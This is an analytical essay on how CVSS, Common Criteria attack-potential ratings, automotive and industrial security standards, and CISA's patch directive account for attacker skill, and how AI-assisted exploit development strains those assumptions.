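Suppose an attacker can reach a flaw over the internet, needs no account and no help from a user, and gains complete control. CVSS assigns 0.85 each to network access, no privileges and no user interaction, and 0.56 to each of the three kinds of damage. It assigns 0.77 to low Attack Complexity and 0.44 to high.

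Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.873

Exploitability, low complexity = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

Exploitability, high complexity = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.221

The sum is 9.760 with low attack complexity, which rounds up to 9.8, and 8.094 with high complexity, which rounds up to 8.1. The analyst's judgement of complexity therefore determines whether the flaw is rated Critical or High.

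FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels by judgement, then had the consultancy Deloitte help adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced those levels. The constants 0.77 and 0.44 come from that process, not from a count of how many attackers can overcome an obstacle. The group accepted errors of up to 0.5, so a combination it meant to rate High can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

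Version 3.1 has a second, smaller reduction for effort. If no exploit code exists, the user may multiply the score by 0.91, which takes the low-complexity case from 9.8 to 9.0, still Critical. If an official fix exists, the user may also multiply by 0.95, which brings the score to 8.5. FIRST reasoned that urgency falls as a fix becomes final. But a published fix also helps attackers write an exploit, so a patch that nobody has installed yet is a poor reason to lower the score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists the removal of the fix metric among its changes.

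### The same flaw under version 4.0

For version 4.0, FIRST replaced the formula with a ranking. Its working group sorted about 15 million combinations of metric values into 270 sets of similar severity, and experts ranked the sets by comparing them. Each set has a score in a lookup table.

To find the right set, a calculator gives the flaw a level from 0 (most severe) to 1 or 2 on each of six counts:

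1. how easily an attacker can reach it
2. whether obstacles stand in the way
3. how much damage it does to the vulnerable system
4. how much damage it does to other systems
5. how far exploitation has got (Exploit Maturity)
6. whether the damage falls on something the user especially needs

The six levels form a code. The example flaw gets 000200, where the 2 means it does not harm other systems. The Linux distribution Debian has a copy of the table in its scoring software, *constants4.py*, which gives this code 9.3. A last step can subtract a fraction of a point for flaws less severe than the worst in their set, but here it subtracts nothing. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, published in January 2026, also gives this flaw 9.3.

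Exploit Maturity changes the fifth digit, and high Attack Complexity changes the second from 0 to 1. The table shows the results.

| Exploit Maturity | What the user knows | Score, low complexity | Score, high complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not Defined | No reliable information, or nobody has checked | 9.3 (Critical) | 9.2 (Critical) |
| Attacked | Someone has reported attacks, or tools exist that simplify them | 9.3 (Critical) | 9.2 (Critical) |
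| Proof-of-Concept | Exploit code is public, with no reported attacks or simplifying tools | 8.9 (High) | 8.2 (High) |
| Unreported | No public exploit code, reported attacks or simplifying tools | 8.1 (High) | 7.2 (High) |

Attacker effort lowers this flaw's score by 2.4 points in version 3.1, from 9.8 to 7.4, and by a similar 2.1 points in version 4.0. But most of the reduction has moved from Attack Complexity to Exploit Maturity. High complexity alone lowered the score by 1.7 points in version 3.1. In version 4.0 it lowers the score by only 0.1, and has a larger effect only after a user has entered a lower Exploit Maturity.

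This does not hold for flaws that are harder to reach. The next table changes only the attacker's position and leaves Exploit Maturity unset.

| Where the attacker must be | 3.1, low complexity | 3.1, high complexity | 4.0, low complexity | 4.0, high complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the internet | 9.8 | 8.1 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| On the same local network | 8.8 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| At the machine itself | 6.8 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 5.4 |

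In version 3.1, high attack complexity lowers the score most for the most exposed flaws, but in these version 4.0 examples it lowers the score least for them. Version 4.0 scores are therefore more reliable when attacker skill is easy to obtain, because a skilled AI system helps more with flaws that can be attacked from anywhere than with those that require physical access.

The new table also limits the combined effect of obstacles. Attack Complexity shares its digit with Attack Requirements, a metric for conditions that hinder an attack, such as having to win a race between two processes. Once either metric has lowered the level, the other has no further effect. In FIRST's example, a high-complexity flaw on a local network scores 7.7 with or without an Attack Requirement.

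### Does CVSS assume unskilled attackers?

Critics often say that CVSS scores depend on attackers lacking skill. In a TechRadar opinion piece, a director at the software security company Black Duck makes this criticism and names Attack Complexity and the availability of proof-of-concept code as signals that led security teams to believe they could wait.

In its CVSS rules, FIRST tells analysts to assume the attacker has "advanced knowledge of the target system", including its general configuration and default defences, and "perfect knowledge of the vulnerability". If an attack works every time, its complexity is rated low "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities".

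CVSS has therefore never lowered a score to reflect some of the hardest work in hacking. Suppose a specialist needs six months to write an exploit, which then works on every vulnerable machine without having to bypass a defence. The analyst should still rate the attack complexity as low. AI might cut the six months to an afternoon, but the base score would not need to change because development time was never part of it. Analysts also disregard how the attacker found the flaw, so AI that finds flaws faster gives them more vulnerabilities to score but does not make any score wrong.

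The rules do consider how many people could attack. FIRST rates network flaws higher than flaws that require physical access to a device because more potential attackers can reach them. This is a judgement about access, though, and AI does not give attackers physical access to a device.

The CVSS metrics for exploit code mention skill explicitly. In both versions, FIRST explains that easy-to-use public code adds unskilled people to the pool of potential attackers. In its version 3.1 definition of proof-of-concept code, FIRST also says that the code may need "substantial modification by a skilled attacker". Scores that include these metrics therefore contain a skill discount, even though the base metrics assume a well-informed attacker.

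Some users also give attacker skill more weight in CVSS than FIRST does. *Assess severity of a vulnerability*, documentation from the digital certificate company DigiCert, describes high Attack Complexity as requiring "significant effort and skills". An analyst who followed that description would lower scores in cases where FIRST's rules do not allow it. The charge that CVSS counts attacker skill as a safeguard therefore describes how some people use CVSS better than it describes the base metrics.

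### The effort left in Attack Complexity

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* rates attack complexity as high if the attacker must invest "some measurable amount of effort" before expecting success. Its examples are gathering details about the particular target, overcoming advanced protections, winning a race condition through repeated attempts, and getting into the network path between the victim and a server. A footnote adds that the rating does not measure how much effort is needed, so the metric's value is 0.44 whether the attack takes an hour's work or a year's.

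Version 4.0 narrows the definition, so complexity is high only if the attacker must get around something that exists for security. The number of attempts and the time they take do not count. FIRST moved race conditions and network position to Attack Requirements. The two main cases of high complexity it gives are defeating a protection such as address space layout randomisation and obtaining a secret specific to one target, such as an encryption key.

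AI affects the two cases differently. A model that is better at writing exploits may get past a protection faster, but it cannot work out a well-made random key by reasoning about the software. The attacker still has to break or steal something, and do so again for each target. Obtaining a secret therefore depends less on skill, so a discount for it in the severity score should stay valid longer.

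The evidence on protections is mixed. Claude Mythos Preview's gains on a benchmark that leaves browser protections switched on suggest that some of the work of bypassing them is getting easier. However, address randomisation helped to hold off mass attacks on PHP2Shell for at least a week. There is still some reason to lower a vulnerability's score for such a protection, though probably less than when FIRST set the constants.

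The complexity rating stays high even if an attacker needs only ten minutes with a model to defeat a protection, because the attacker still has to defeat it. FIRST defines base metrics as "constant over time", which makes sense for a description of the software. But CVSS lowers the score because the obstacle makes success less likely, and that likelihood can change while the software stays the same.

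PHP2Shell's score of 9.2 matches the one version 4.0 gives the example flaw when complexity is high. Several other combinations of metric values also produce 9.2, so users cannot tell from the score alone whether the analyst counted address randomisation. They would have to read the full list of values, which FIRST requires publishers to provide with the score.

### A discount that users have to claim

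Exploit Maturity can lower a score by more points, but only if the user sets it to Proof-of-Concept or Unreported. If the user leaves it unset, the calculation treats the flaw as Attacked. FIRST says in its consumer guide that an unset metric assumes a malicious actor has a working exploit. The base scores that vendors publish under version 4.0 therefore include no discount for a missing exploit.

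FIRST wants users to enter these values. It says that only 3 to 5% of catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits, and warns that relying on base scores can waste effort on the wrong flaws. The guide describes levels of maturity in how organisations use CVSS. Threat information is the first addition after the base score, partly because the data are cheap and easy to automate. One source the guide suggests is the KEV catalog, the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. An organisation that followed this advice fully could lower its scores for most of the flaws it faces.

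The reduction can be larger for a well-protected system. In one of FIRST's examples, the score of the flaw that started at 9.3 falls to 5.4 because an attacker would need to be on the local network, get past an intrusion prevention system, hold administrator rights and persuade a user to act. If no exploit has been reported, entering Unreported lowers the score further to 2.0, which moves it from Medium to Low. This drop of 3.4 points is nearly three times as large as the one for the exposed server.

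FIRST recommends that organisations validate a control before lowering a score because of it. An engineer can test whether an intrusion prevention system blocks an attack, but nobody can run a similar test to confirm that no attacker has an exploit. The organisation can only check sources that record exploits after someone has noticed them.

The definitions also treat private tools unevenly. A flaw counts as Attacked if a tool that simplifies exploitation is available "publicly or privately". But to rate a flaw Proof-of-Concept or Unreported, a user only needs to be unaware of any attacks or *public* tools. A user who doesn't know about a private tool can therefore meet the conditions for a discount even though the tool exists.

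### What "no public exploit" still tells a defender

The absence of a public exploit used to support the conclusions that unskilled attackers could not use the flaw, that exploiting it was probably difficult, and that few attackers were currently interested in it. AI weakens these conclusions to different degrees.

AI most weakens the conclusion about unskilled attackers. CVE-GENIE, using models from 2025, reproduced about half of the vulnerabilities it attempted. Suppose 4 in 100 published flaws have a known exploit and the system could exploit half of the other 96. Then anyone with such a system could produce exploits for 48 of every 100 flaws that have no known exploit today. The true share might be lower, because flaws that nobody has exploited may be harder to exploit than average, or higher, because models have improved. Either way, the lack of public exploit code no longer means that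 an attacker would have to write it unaided.

The lack of a public exploit is stronger evidence that a flaw is hard to exploit when more people have tried to write one. After much of the security industry had worked on PHP2Shell for a week, the lack of a reliable public exploit was good evidence that exploitation was hard. For an obscure flaw in a little-used library, it may only mean that nobody has asked a model to write one. Exploit Maturity has no value for "many have tried and failed", so both flaws could have their scores reduced in the same way.

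The conclusion about interest holds up best. An exploit that is easy to write does not give anyone a reason to attack a particular company, and criminals can still pursue only some of the available targets. An attack today is probably less likely on a flaw with no reported attacks than on one that criminals are already using. But that information now goes out of date sooner. If writing the exploit takes hours, an Unreported value from last month may be of little use. FIRST recommends updating the metric as often as possible and automating the process, but leaves the timetable to each organisation.

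The metric can also make a flaw look more dangerous than it is, because attempts count as attacks even if none succeeds. Almost all the recorded attempts on PHP2Shell failed. Under the rules, users should have set the flaw to Attacked when the first attempts became public, while working attacks were still rare. In this case Exploit Maturity gave defenders an early warning, without lowering the score to account for the skill attackers needed.

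A stricter reading of the rules would remove the discount altogether. A general-purpose model that writes exploits on request is arguably a publicly available tool that simplifies exploitation. If so, every flaw within its ability should count as Attacked. FIRST's example of such a tool is an exploit toolkit, which suggests that FIRST had ready-made attacks on particular flaws in mind, but the wording does not exclude a model. Under this reading, however, Exploit Maturity would no longer distinguish flaws that criminals are using from flaws that they could use.

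### Complaints that predate AI

Many complaints about CVSS do not depend on AI's ability to write code. One is that analysts disagree about scores. In late 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave a curl vulnerability 9.1, while curl's own security team rated it low. According to *CVSS is dead to us*, a curl developer asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3 at most, and within ninety minutes the agency changed it to 3.4 without explanation.

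Analysts also disagree about attack complexity. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023) compares NIST's ratings with those of CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities. The two agreed on 83.8% of metric values. For one flaw from 2017, CERT/CC rated the complexity high and NIST rated it low. Under version 3.1, that difference alone can change the score by up to 1.7 points for a flaw whose damage stays within one component.

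The curl score moved by 5.7 points, more than twice the full discount for effort on the exposed server in either version. This is an extreme case, chosen to make a point, so it does not show how large disagreements usually are. But it suggests that for some flaws, who does the scoring matters more than whether the score allows correctly for attacker skill, a problem that would remain even if CVSS dropped every skill discount.

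Another old complaint is that organisations treat severity as risk. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section headed "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk", and NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* has a similar warning. A flaw can be severe and still pose little risk to a company that has switched off the affected feature. The opinion piece in TechRadar partly repeats this complaint when it urges executives to stop treating CVSS likelihood as a true probability. A base score was not a probability before AI either. FIRST adds to the confusion by describing Exploit Maturity as measuring the "likelihood of the vulnerability being attacked".

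The curl developer's main objection is that no single CVSS score can suit more than twenty billion installations, and AI does not change that argument much. AI instead makes an obstacle a less reliable sign of how long attackers will be delayed, and the lack of a public exploit a less reliable sign that few people can write one.

### How FIRST has responded

FIRST's existing rules are its best answer to the criticism about unskilled attackers, because they assume a knowledgeable attacker and treat missing threat information as the worst case. Its newer advice is harder to reconcile with cheap exploits. The threat metrics section of FIRST's January 2026 guide encourages users to lower a score if they know of no exploit, and it does not mention AI, although CVE-GENIE's results had been public for about four months.

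In Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami*, FIRST's chief executive, Chris Gibson, responds to the surge in vulnerabilities and the shrinking time to exploitation by calling for countries to cooperate on one global catalogue instead of building regional ones. A single catalogue would help defenders keep track of more flaws, but it would not change how anyone scores them. A member of the CVSS working group responded to the older complaint about inconsistency in a reply to the curl post, saying the group was discussing guidance for scoring a library separately on each platform.

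Users therefore get conflicting advice. FIRST tells them to lower scores when they know of no exploit, while the Black Duck director writes in TechRadar that clear documentation and exposure should be enough to raise a flaw's priority. Following the director's advice for an exposed server would mean leaving Exploit Maturity unset, which keeps the score at 9.3. This is the safer choice for a well-documented flaw that anyone on the internet can reach, because the lower score depends on a shortage of exploit writers, which AI is reducing. If an organisation did the same for every flaw, more of its scores would stay in the top bands and would be less help to engineers deciding what to fix first. FIRST also lets vendors record whether attackers could automate an attack, which would help with that decision but doesn't affect the score.

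## Security ratings that award points for expertise

CVSS mostly leaves attacker skill out of its base score, but several other security schemes explicitly assign points for it. The best known is the Common Criteria, an international standard under which accredited laboratories examine products such as smart cards and firewalls before a certification body issues a certificate. The laboratories follow Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), which has the same content as ISO/IEC 18045, according to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024).

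A product can be certified with flaws the laboratory knows about if they are hard enough to exploit, according to a guide to the method by IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology. Evaluators call these flaws residual. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro point out in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* that evaluators do not consider how much damage such a flaw could do, because the method always assumes the worst impact. The decision to accept a flaw therefore depends only on the effort an attacker must make to exploit it.

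### How evaluators add up an attack

Evaluators measure that effort as attack potential, the sum of points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 within a day, 1 within a week, 2 within a fortnight, 4 within a month and 7 within two; each further month adds 2 or 3, reaching 17 at six months; 19 beyond that |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
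| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the flaw, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient attacker knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and how to devise new attacks. Restricted information is the kind a developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement.

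The total falls into one of five bands. Products face one of five levels of vulnerability testing, and the band determines which levels a product with that flaw can still pass.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

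Suppose an attack takes an expert two months and requires restricted information, a moderate window of opportunity and specialised equipment. AI might shorten the work to two weeks, enable a proficient attacker to do it instead of an expert, or both.

| Case | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 24 | High |
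| Less expertise only | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 21 | High |
| Less time only | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 19 | Moderate |
| Less of both | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 | Moderate |

A product tested at level 4 passes if this flaw scores 24 points and fails if it scores 19 or 16. Of the two savings, only the one in time is enough by itself to change the result. Expertise can contribute at most 8 of the 57 possible points, while time can contribute 19. But much of that time is skilled work, so these ratings give more credit for attacker skill than the expertise points show. An AI system that made experts faster and didn't help novices could still move a flaw into a lower band.

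If AI cut the work to a day and removed the need for any expertise, the total would still be 11, because the attacker would still need the information, the access and the equipment. A flaw in software that anyone can reach over the internet may have no such minimum. Suppose an expert needs six months and must write an elaborate attack program, which counts as specialised equipment. The total is 17 + 6 + 4 = 27, and the product can pass at every level. If a public AI model lets a proficient person do all of this within a week, the total is 1 + 3 = 4, and the product fails at every level. The example assumes a very capable model, but it shows that software ratings can depend heavily on the factors AI is likely to change.

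Evaluators would also have to decide whether the model is equipment. Common Criteria treats equipment as standard if attackers can readily obtain it, and as bespoke if its distribution is controlled. A model that anyone can rent or download would presumably add no points. A restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview looks more like bespoke equipment, worth 7 points. The software attack would then total 11 with a restricted model and fall to 4 once a public model could do the same work. A product tested at level 2 would go from passing to failing, although neither the product nor the flaw had changed.

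Evaluators already handle a similar change when someone publishes an attack tool. In one of IPA's examples, an expert spends up to two weeks modifying a tool from the internet, which scores 12 points. In another, a proficient person uses a published tool as it is, which scores 3. The 9-point difference is the credit a product gets because attackers have to adapt the tool. A model that adapts tools on request would remove much of that credit even if nobody published a new tool, so an evaluator who only searched the internet for ready-made attacks would miss the change.

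### Finding an attack and repeating it

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) interprets the general method for these devices. Its rules separate the effort of working out an attack from the effort of repeating it on another card. The first phase, identification, includes developing the attack and showing that it works. It ends with a step-by-step script, which the rules assume a different attacker uses in the second phase, exploitation. Under these rules, writing an exploit is therefore mostly part of identification.

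| Time or expertise needed | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than one week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than one month | 3 | 6 |
| More than one month | 5 | 8 |
| Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| Expert | 5 | 4 |
| Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |

AI probably reduces the effort of identifying an attack more than the effort of repeating it, since much of identification is analysis and programming. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, by CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, describes "a new tempo in vulnerability discovery". Repeating an attack on a smart card may still require someone to get hold of the card and work on it with laboratory tools.

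The time scale gives fewer points for identifying an attack than for exploiting it over the same period. Suppose an expert needs more than a month to work out an attack (5 points for time and 5 for expertise), a proficient person can then repeat it in under a week (4 and 2), and the remaining factors add 16, for a total of 32. Under the bands in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), a card scoring 31 or more withstands attackers of High potential. If AI lets a proficient person work out the attack in under a week (2 and 2), the total falls to 26, and the card withstands only those of Moderate potential.

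Even then, each further card would take an attacker up to a week. A bank might reasonably worry less about such an attack than about one that takes minutes per card. The smart-card rules separate the phases because certificate users need this information to manage risk, but evaluators add the two subtotals before they assign a band. Anyone who sees only the band cannot tell whether the difficulty lies in the part that AI has made easier.

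Cards that share a secret key are more exposed. If an attacker extracts the shared master key during identification, the rules generally give no points for exploitation, because the script will already contain the key. All the points then depend on how hard the attack was to work out the first time.

Under the Joint Interpretation Library, evaluators also stop giving points for the time or expertise needed to develop an attack technique once certification bodies decide that the technique is mature. This works well for a technique that has spread through the industry, but an AI system might simultaneously reduce the time and expertise needed to develop many techniques, including ones nobody has tried. Certification bodies could still account for that through the ordinary time and expertise points if they had evidence of the reduction.

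The number of points awarded for expertise varies between rulebooks. An attack that requires an expert throughout gets 6 points for expertise under the general method and 9 under the smart-card rules. It gets 5 under ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), the EU cybersecurity agency's rules for products such as the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. The raw points are not directly comparable because the bands also differ, but the variation suggests that the numbers come from negotiation and experience. Common Criteria states that its own values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

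ENISA's rules also discount unattended work. Evaluators count labour in eight-hour days, but divide the time by three when nobody needs to be present, because a computer can work around the clock. An AI agent that ran alone for 24 hours would therefore count as one working day. It is not obvious how the rule would apply to a thousand agents that each run for an hour.

O'Donoghue, who chairs a group on attack methods at the industry association GlobalPlatform, objects that evaluators now apply the smart-card rules to products the rules do not suit. A connected device often has a unique key, receives regular updates and faces remote attacks more than physical ones. The rules also barely account for attacks that combine several flaws, and early users found Mythos Preview strong at such attacks. In slides from May 2026, O'Donoghue lists "Agentic AI (new topic)" under the time needed to build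 an exploit but does not propose any points for it.

### How car makers use the same points

Car makers use a version of attack potential under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles. UN rules require them to assess a vehicle's risks before they can get approval to sell a model. The standard offers three example methods for rating how feasible an attack is, and one of them adds up the five attack-potential factors. A lower total means an easier attack and so a higher feasibility rating: 0 to 13 is High, 14 to 19 Medium, 20 to 24 Low and 25 or more Very low.

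The time scale is coarser than in the general method. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists 4 points for an attack that takes up to a month and 17 for one that takes up to six months. The two-month attack that scored 24 in the first example would score 17 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 34 here, and its two-week version would score 4 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 18. The same saving in time and expertise lowered the rating by one band under the general method, but here it moves the rating by two bands, from Very low feasibility to Medium.

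ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, show how much a rating can change when an attacker no longer needs inside information. They rated two versions of one attack, the first relying on confidential design data and the second doing without it.

| Factor | With design data | Without design data | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
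| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 (Low) | 8 (High) | 13 |

With equally severe consequences, the risk value rises from 3 to the maximum of 5. The change in knowledge points alone would have reduced the total to 14, which is Medium, so reaching High also required lower points for time and expertise. Ud din and Ahmed assigned the points themselves. The second version would stay at High with up to 5 more points, but scoring the first just 2 points lower would make it Medium and shrink the change to one band.

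The saving came from ordinary statistics, without an AI assistant, but AI could have a similar effect. Common Criteria notes that the factors can partly replace one another, and an attacker who can analyse a product easily may not need its confidential documents. When evaluators count critical design information, ENISA already requires them to explain why time and expertise could not replace it. As AI reduces the effort of analysis, that explanation will be harder to give.

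Breier and Hou found a similarly large difference between the first attacker to work out a hardware attack and someone who follows the published method. One attack step scored 27 (Very low feasibility) for the first attacker and 11 (High) for a follower with unlimited access. With less access, the follower's rating could drop to Medium or Low. They recommend rating such steps for a follower and giving no credit for a component's resistance until there is evidence for it. An AI model that could work out the method would put the first attacker in a position much closer to the follower's.

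Their paper also reviews earlier criticism of the factors. Greiner and colleagues reported that the approach gives inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality, partly because analysts interpret "window of opportunity" very differently. ud din and Ahmed add that none of the five factors covers detection. The standard gave the maximum risk value both to their attack, which monitoring systems almost always missed, and to others that the systems caught easily. They suggest reducing the risk value according to the share of an attack that monitoring detects, which would give credit for a defence that engineers can test.

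### Tiers named after an attacker

Other schemes define each tier by the attacker it is meant to stop and leave the scoring of individual attacks to others. IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, has four main security levels. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple means, few resources, low motivation and generic skills. Levels 3 and 4 cover attackers with sophisticated means and skills specific to industrial systems, with greater resources and motivation at level 4.

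The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 has three assurance levels. Basic is for known basic risks, substantial is for attackers with "limited skills and resources", and high is for state-of-the-art attacks by those with "significant skills and resources". OWASP's skill score, if it measures the attackers' own skill, runs from 1 for no technical skills to 9 for penetration-testing skills. Going from 1 to 9 would raise OWASP's average likelihood score by only one point.

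Neither IEC 62443 nor the EU Act makes clear whether an attacker's skill includes help from an AI model. If it does not, a "substantial" certificate still covers attackers with limited skills, but they can now attempt much harder attacks, which a product built to the old expectations may not stop. If it does, the product still stops the attackers it was designed for, but fewer attackers count as having limited skills. Either way, a buyer who relied on the tier's name gets less protection than before.

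RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that this has already begun. RAND found that in 2025 most novices and technical users failed to solve hard capture-the-flag challenges, even with chatbots and eight hours. People with no security expertise can now solve the same challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. These challenges test the kind of generic skill that separates the lower tiers from the higher ones, though they are not certified products, and RAND cautions that they leave out the help AI gives defenders.

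In IEC 62443, the step from level 2 to level 3 looks the most vulnerable, because a model might supply specialised knowledge of industrial systems. The step from level 3 to level 4 should hold up better, because the two levels require the same skill and differ in resources and motivation. But AI could make some resources less important by doing work that once required a team.

The EU's Common Criteria scheme (EUCC) turns the Act's wording into test levels. According to Malacario and colleagues at Italy's national cybersecurity agency, "substantial" corresponds to testing at levels 1 and 2, and "high" to levels 3, 4 and 5. A product tested at level 3 can therefore hold a "high" certificate while containing a flaw that scores 16 points. In the first example, a merely proficient person could complete a 16-point attack in two weeks, given the restricted information, the access and the equipment.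 The gap between the tier's name and the attacker it stops existed before AI, and more flaws would fall into that gap if AI made skill easier to acquire.

Lighter forms of European certification also award points for the expertise an attack requires. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes an evaluation method that sets a time limit in advance and includes an attack potential calculation.

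### Certificates already issued

Common Criteria certificates typically last five years. One issued in January 2022 could still be valid in December 2026, although its evaluators set the time and expertise points before ChatGPT existed. The certificate does not change when those points become outdated, so someone has to rescore the flaws.

EUCC expects a certificate holder to start a reassessment and recalculate the attack potential for each vulnerability that applies to its product. This should catch newly published flaws, but it is less likely to catch old ones that the evaluators accepted as residual, because attackers have become more capable without anything new being published about those flaws.

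Evaluation records may not list the flaws that AI makes easier to exploit, either. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that hosts the country's certification body, requires evaluators to report only residual flaws in the next band up. In a level 2 evaluation, they report flaws that need Enhanced-Basic attack potential and can leave out those that need Moderate or more. Suppose such a product has an unreported flaw at 15 points and AI removes 8 of them, as in the first example. The flaw now scores 7 and should cause the product to fail, but there may be no record of it to rescore. FMV limits reporting because evaluators would typically not recognise very difficult attacks as possibilities. That is a fair description of how people search, but the limit leaves a gap in the records when those attacks become easier.

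Under Common Criteria, a laboratory evaluating a product assembled from certified components normally does not need to investigate vulnerabilities that were public before the earlier evaluation, but it must do so if a new technology has clearly made them much easier to exploit. AI fits that description well. The rule applies only when someone brings the components together for a new evaluation, so it does not help with products that stay on sale without one.

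Fixing the flaw formally affects the product's certificate, which covers only one version in one configuration. After any change, even a security patch, the developer, the laboratory and the certification body must all do work to keep the certificate valid. Meanwhile, attackers can use AI to compare the patched and unpatched versions within minutes, according to *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, the summary of a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference. Many smart cards cannot easily be updated, so their issuers might have to wait for the next generation, which normally replaces the old one after three to five years.

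Malacario and colleagues tried to speed up reassessment by estimating attack potential from CVSS. They tested two formulas on 20 vulnerabilities, all rated by the same evaluator because evaluators might interpret the factors differently. Each formula put 12 of the 20 in the right band. The better one rated some of the other eight too high and others too low. Such a formula would also leave out much of what AI changes, because it uses CVSS's exploitability score, which doesn't include the time needed to write an exploit.

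### Can evaluators keep the points up to date?

The best defence of these schemes is that their assumption about skill is visible. An evaluator who thinks AI has reduced a two-month attack to two weeks can enter 2 points instead of 7 and explain why, without changing the points table or the standard. IPA tells evaluators that attack potential can fall over time, for instance when a new tool appears, and that they must use current information rather than past evaluations. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) calls for a fresh search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass before the final report.

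A reader of the evaluation report can see which points depended on skill and recalculate them. The schemes can also distinguish skill from access, equipment and inside information, so evaluators can account for AI without assuming that it makes every attack easy.

Revising the rulebooks takes longer. ENISA drafted its security-box rules in June 2023, and the European Commission adopted them in January 2024. That took seven months, while AI cyber capabilities double every 4.7 months, according to the AI Security Institute's February 2026 estimate. The EU's certification group endorsed revised rules from February 2025 the following month, but they were not yet binding when ENISA published them. Evaluators can adjust the inputs before the rules change, but without common guidance, two laboratories could make different assumptions about AI and reach different verdicts on the same product.

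They also need evidence for the new inputs. The Joint Interpretation Library notes that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, so estimates of longer attacks are partly extrapolated. Laboratories could reduce this guesswork by using AI in their own tests, but they would need to judge whether outside attackers could get an equally capable model. Developers can challenge the calculation before the certification body decides, and those whose products are close to a rating boundary have a reason to argue that expertise is still scarce. Malacario and colleagues cite earlier criticism that the analysis is too generic, abstract and subjective, which makes such arguments hard to settle.

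The certification community has started to discuss the problem. The programme for ICCC's autumn 2026 conference in Rome included a panel, *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, on how AI is changing evaluation, including the calculation of attack potential. Another session, *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), favoured adapting certification over replacing it. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) reports that ISO/IEC 25959, a standard in development, will apply attack potential to products that use deep learning. The standard covers attacks on AI products, so it may not specify how many points an evaluator should remove when the attacker uses AI.

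## Patch deadlines that leave attacker skill out

Certification bodies are still working out how to adjust their points for AI. The US government has instead re-anchored its scheme for the software on its own civilian systems, which means it now bases the scheme's tiers on different facts. On 10 June 2026 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for patching software flaws. Each deadline depends on four facts about the flaw and the machine it is on. The skill an attacker needs is not one of them, though one of the four still depends partly on what attackers can do.

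### What the directive replaced

Civilian agencies in the executive branch must follow binding operational directives, which do not cover national security systems. BOD 26-04 replaces two earlier directives. One of them, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. If an agency took its severity ratings from CVSS 3.1, rating the attack as complex could lower a flaw from Critical to High and double the time allowed.

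A 2021 directive created the KEV catalog. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), by the security company Tenable, explains that agencies had 14 days to fix newer flaws in the catalog and six months to fix older ones. Those deadlines did not depend on attacker skill, but they also did not depend on whether anyone could reach the machine or how much control an attacker would gain. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that they faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

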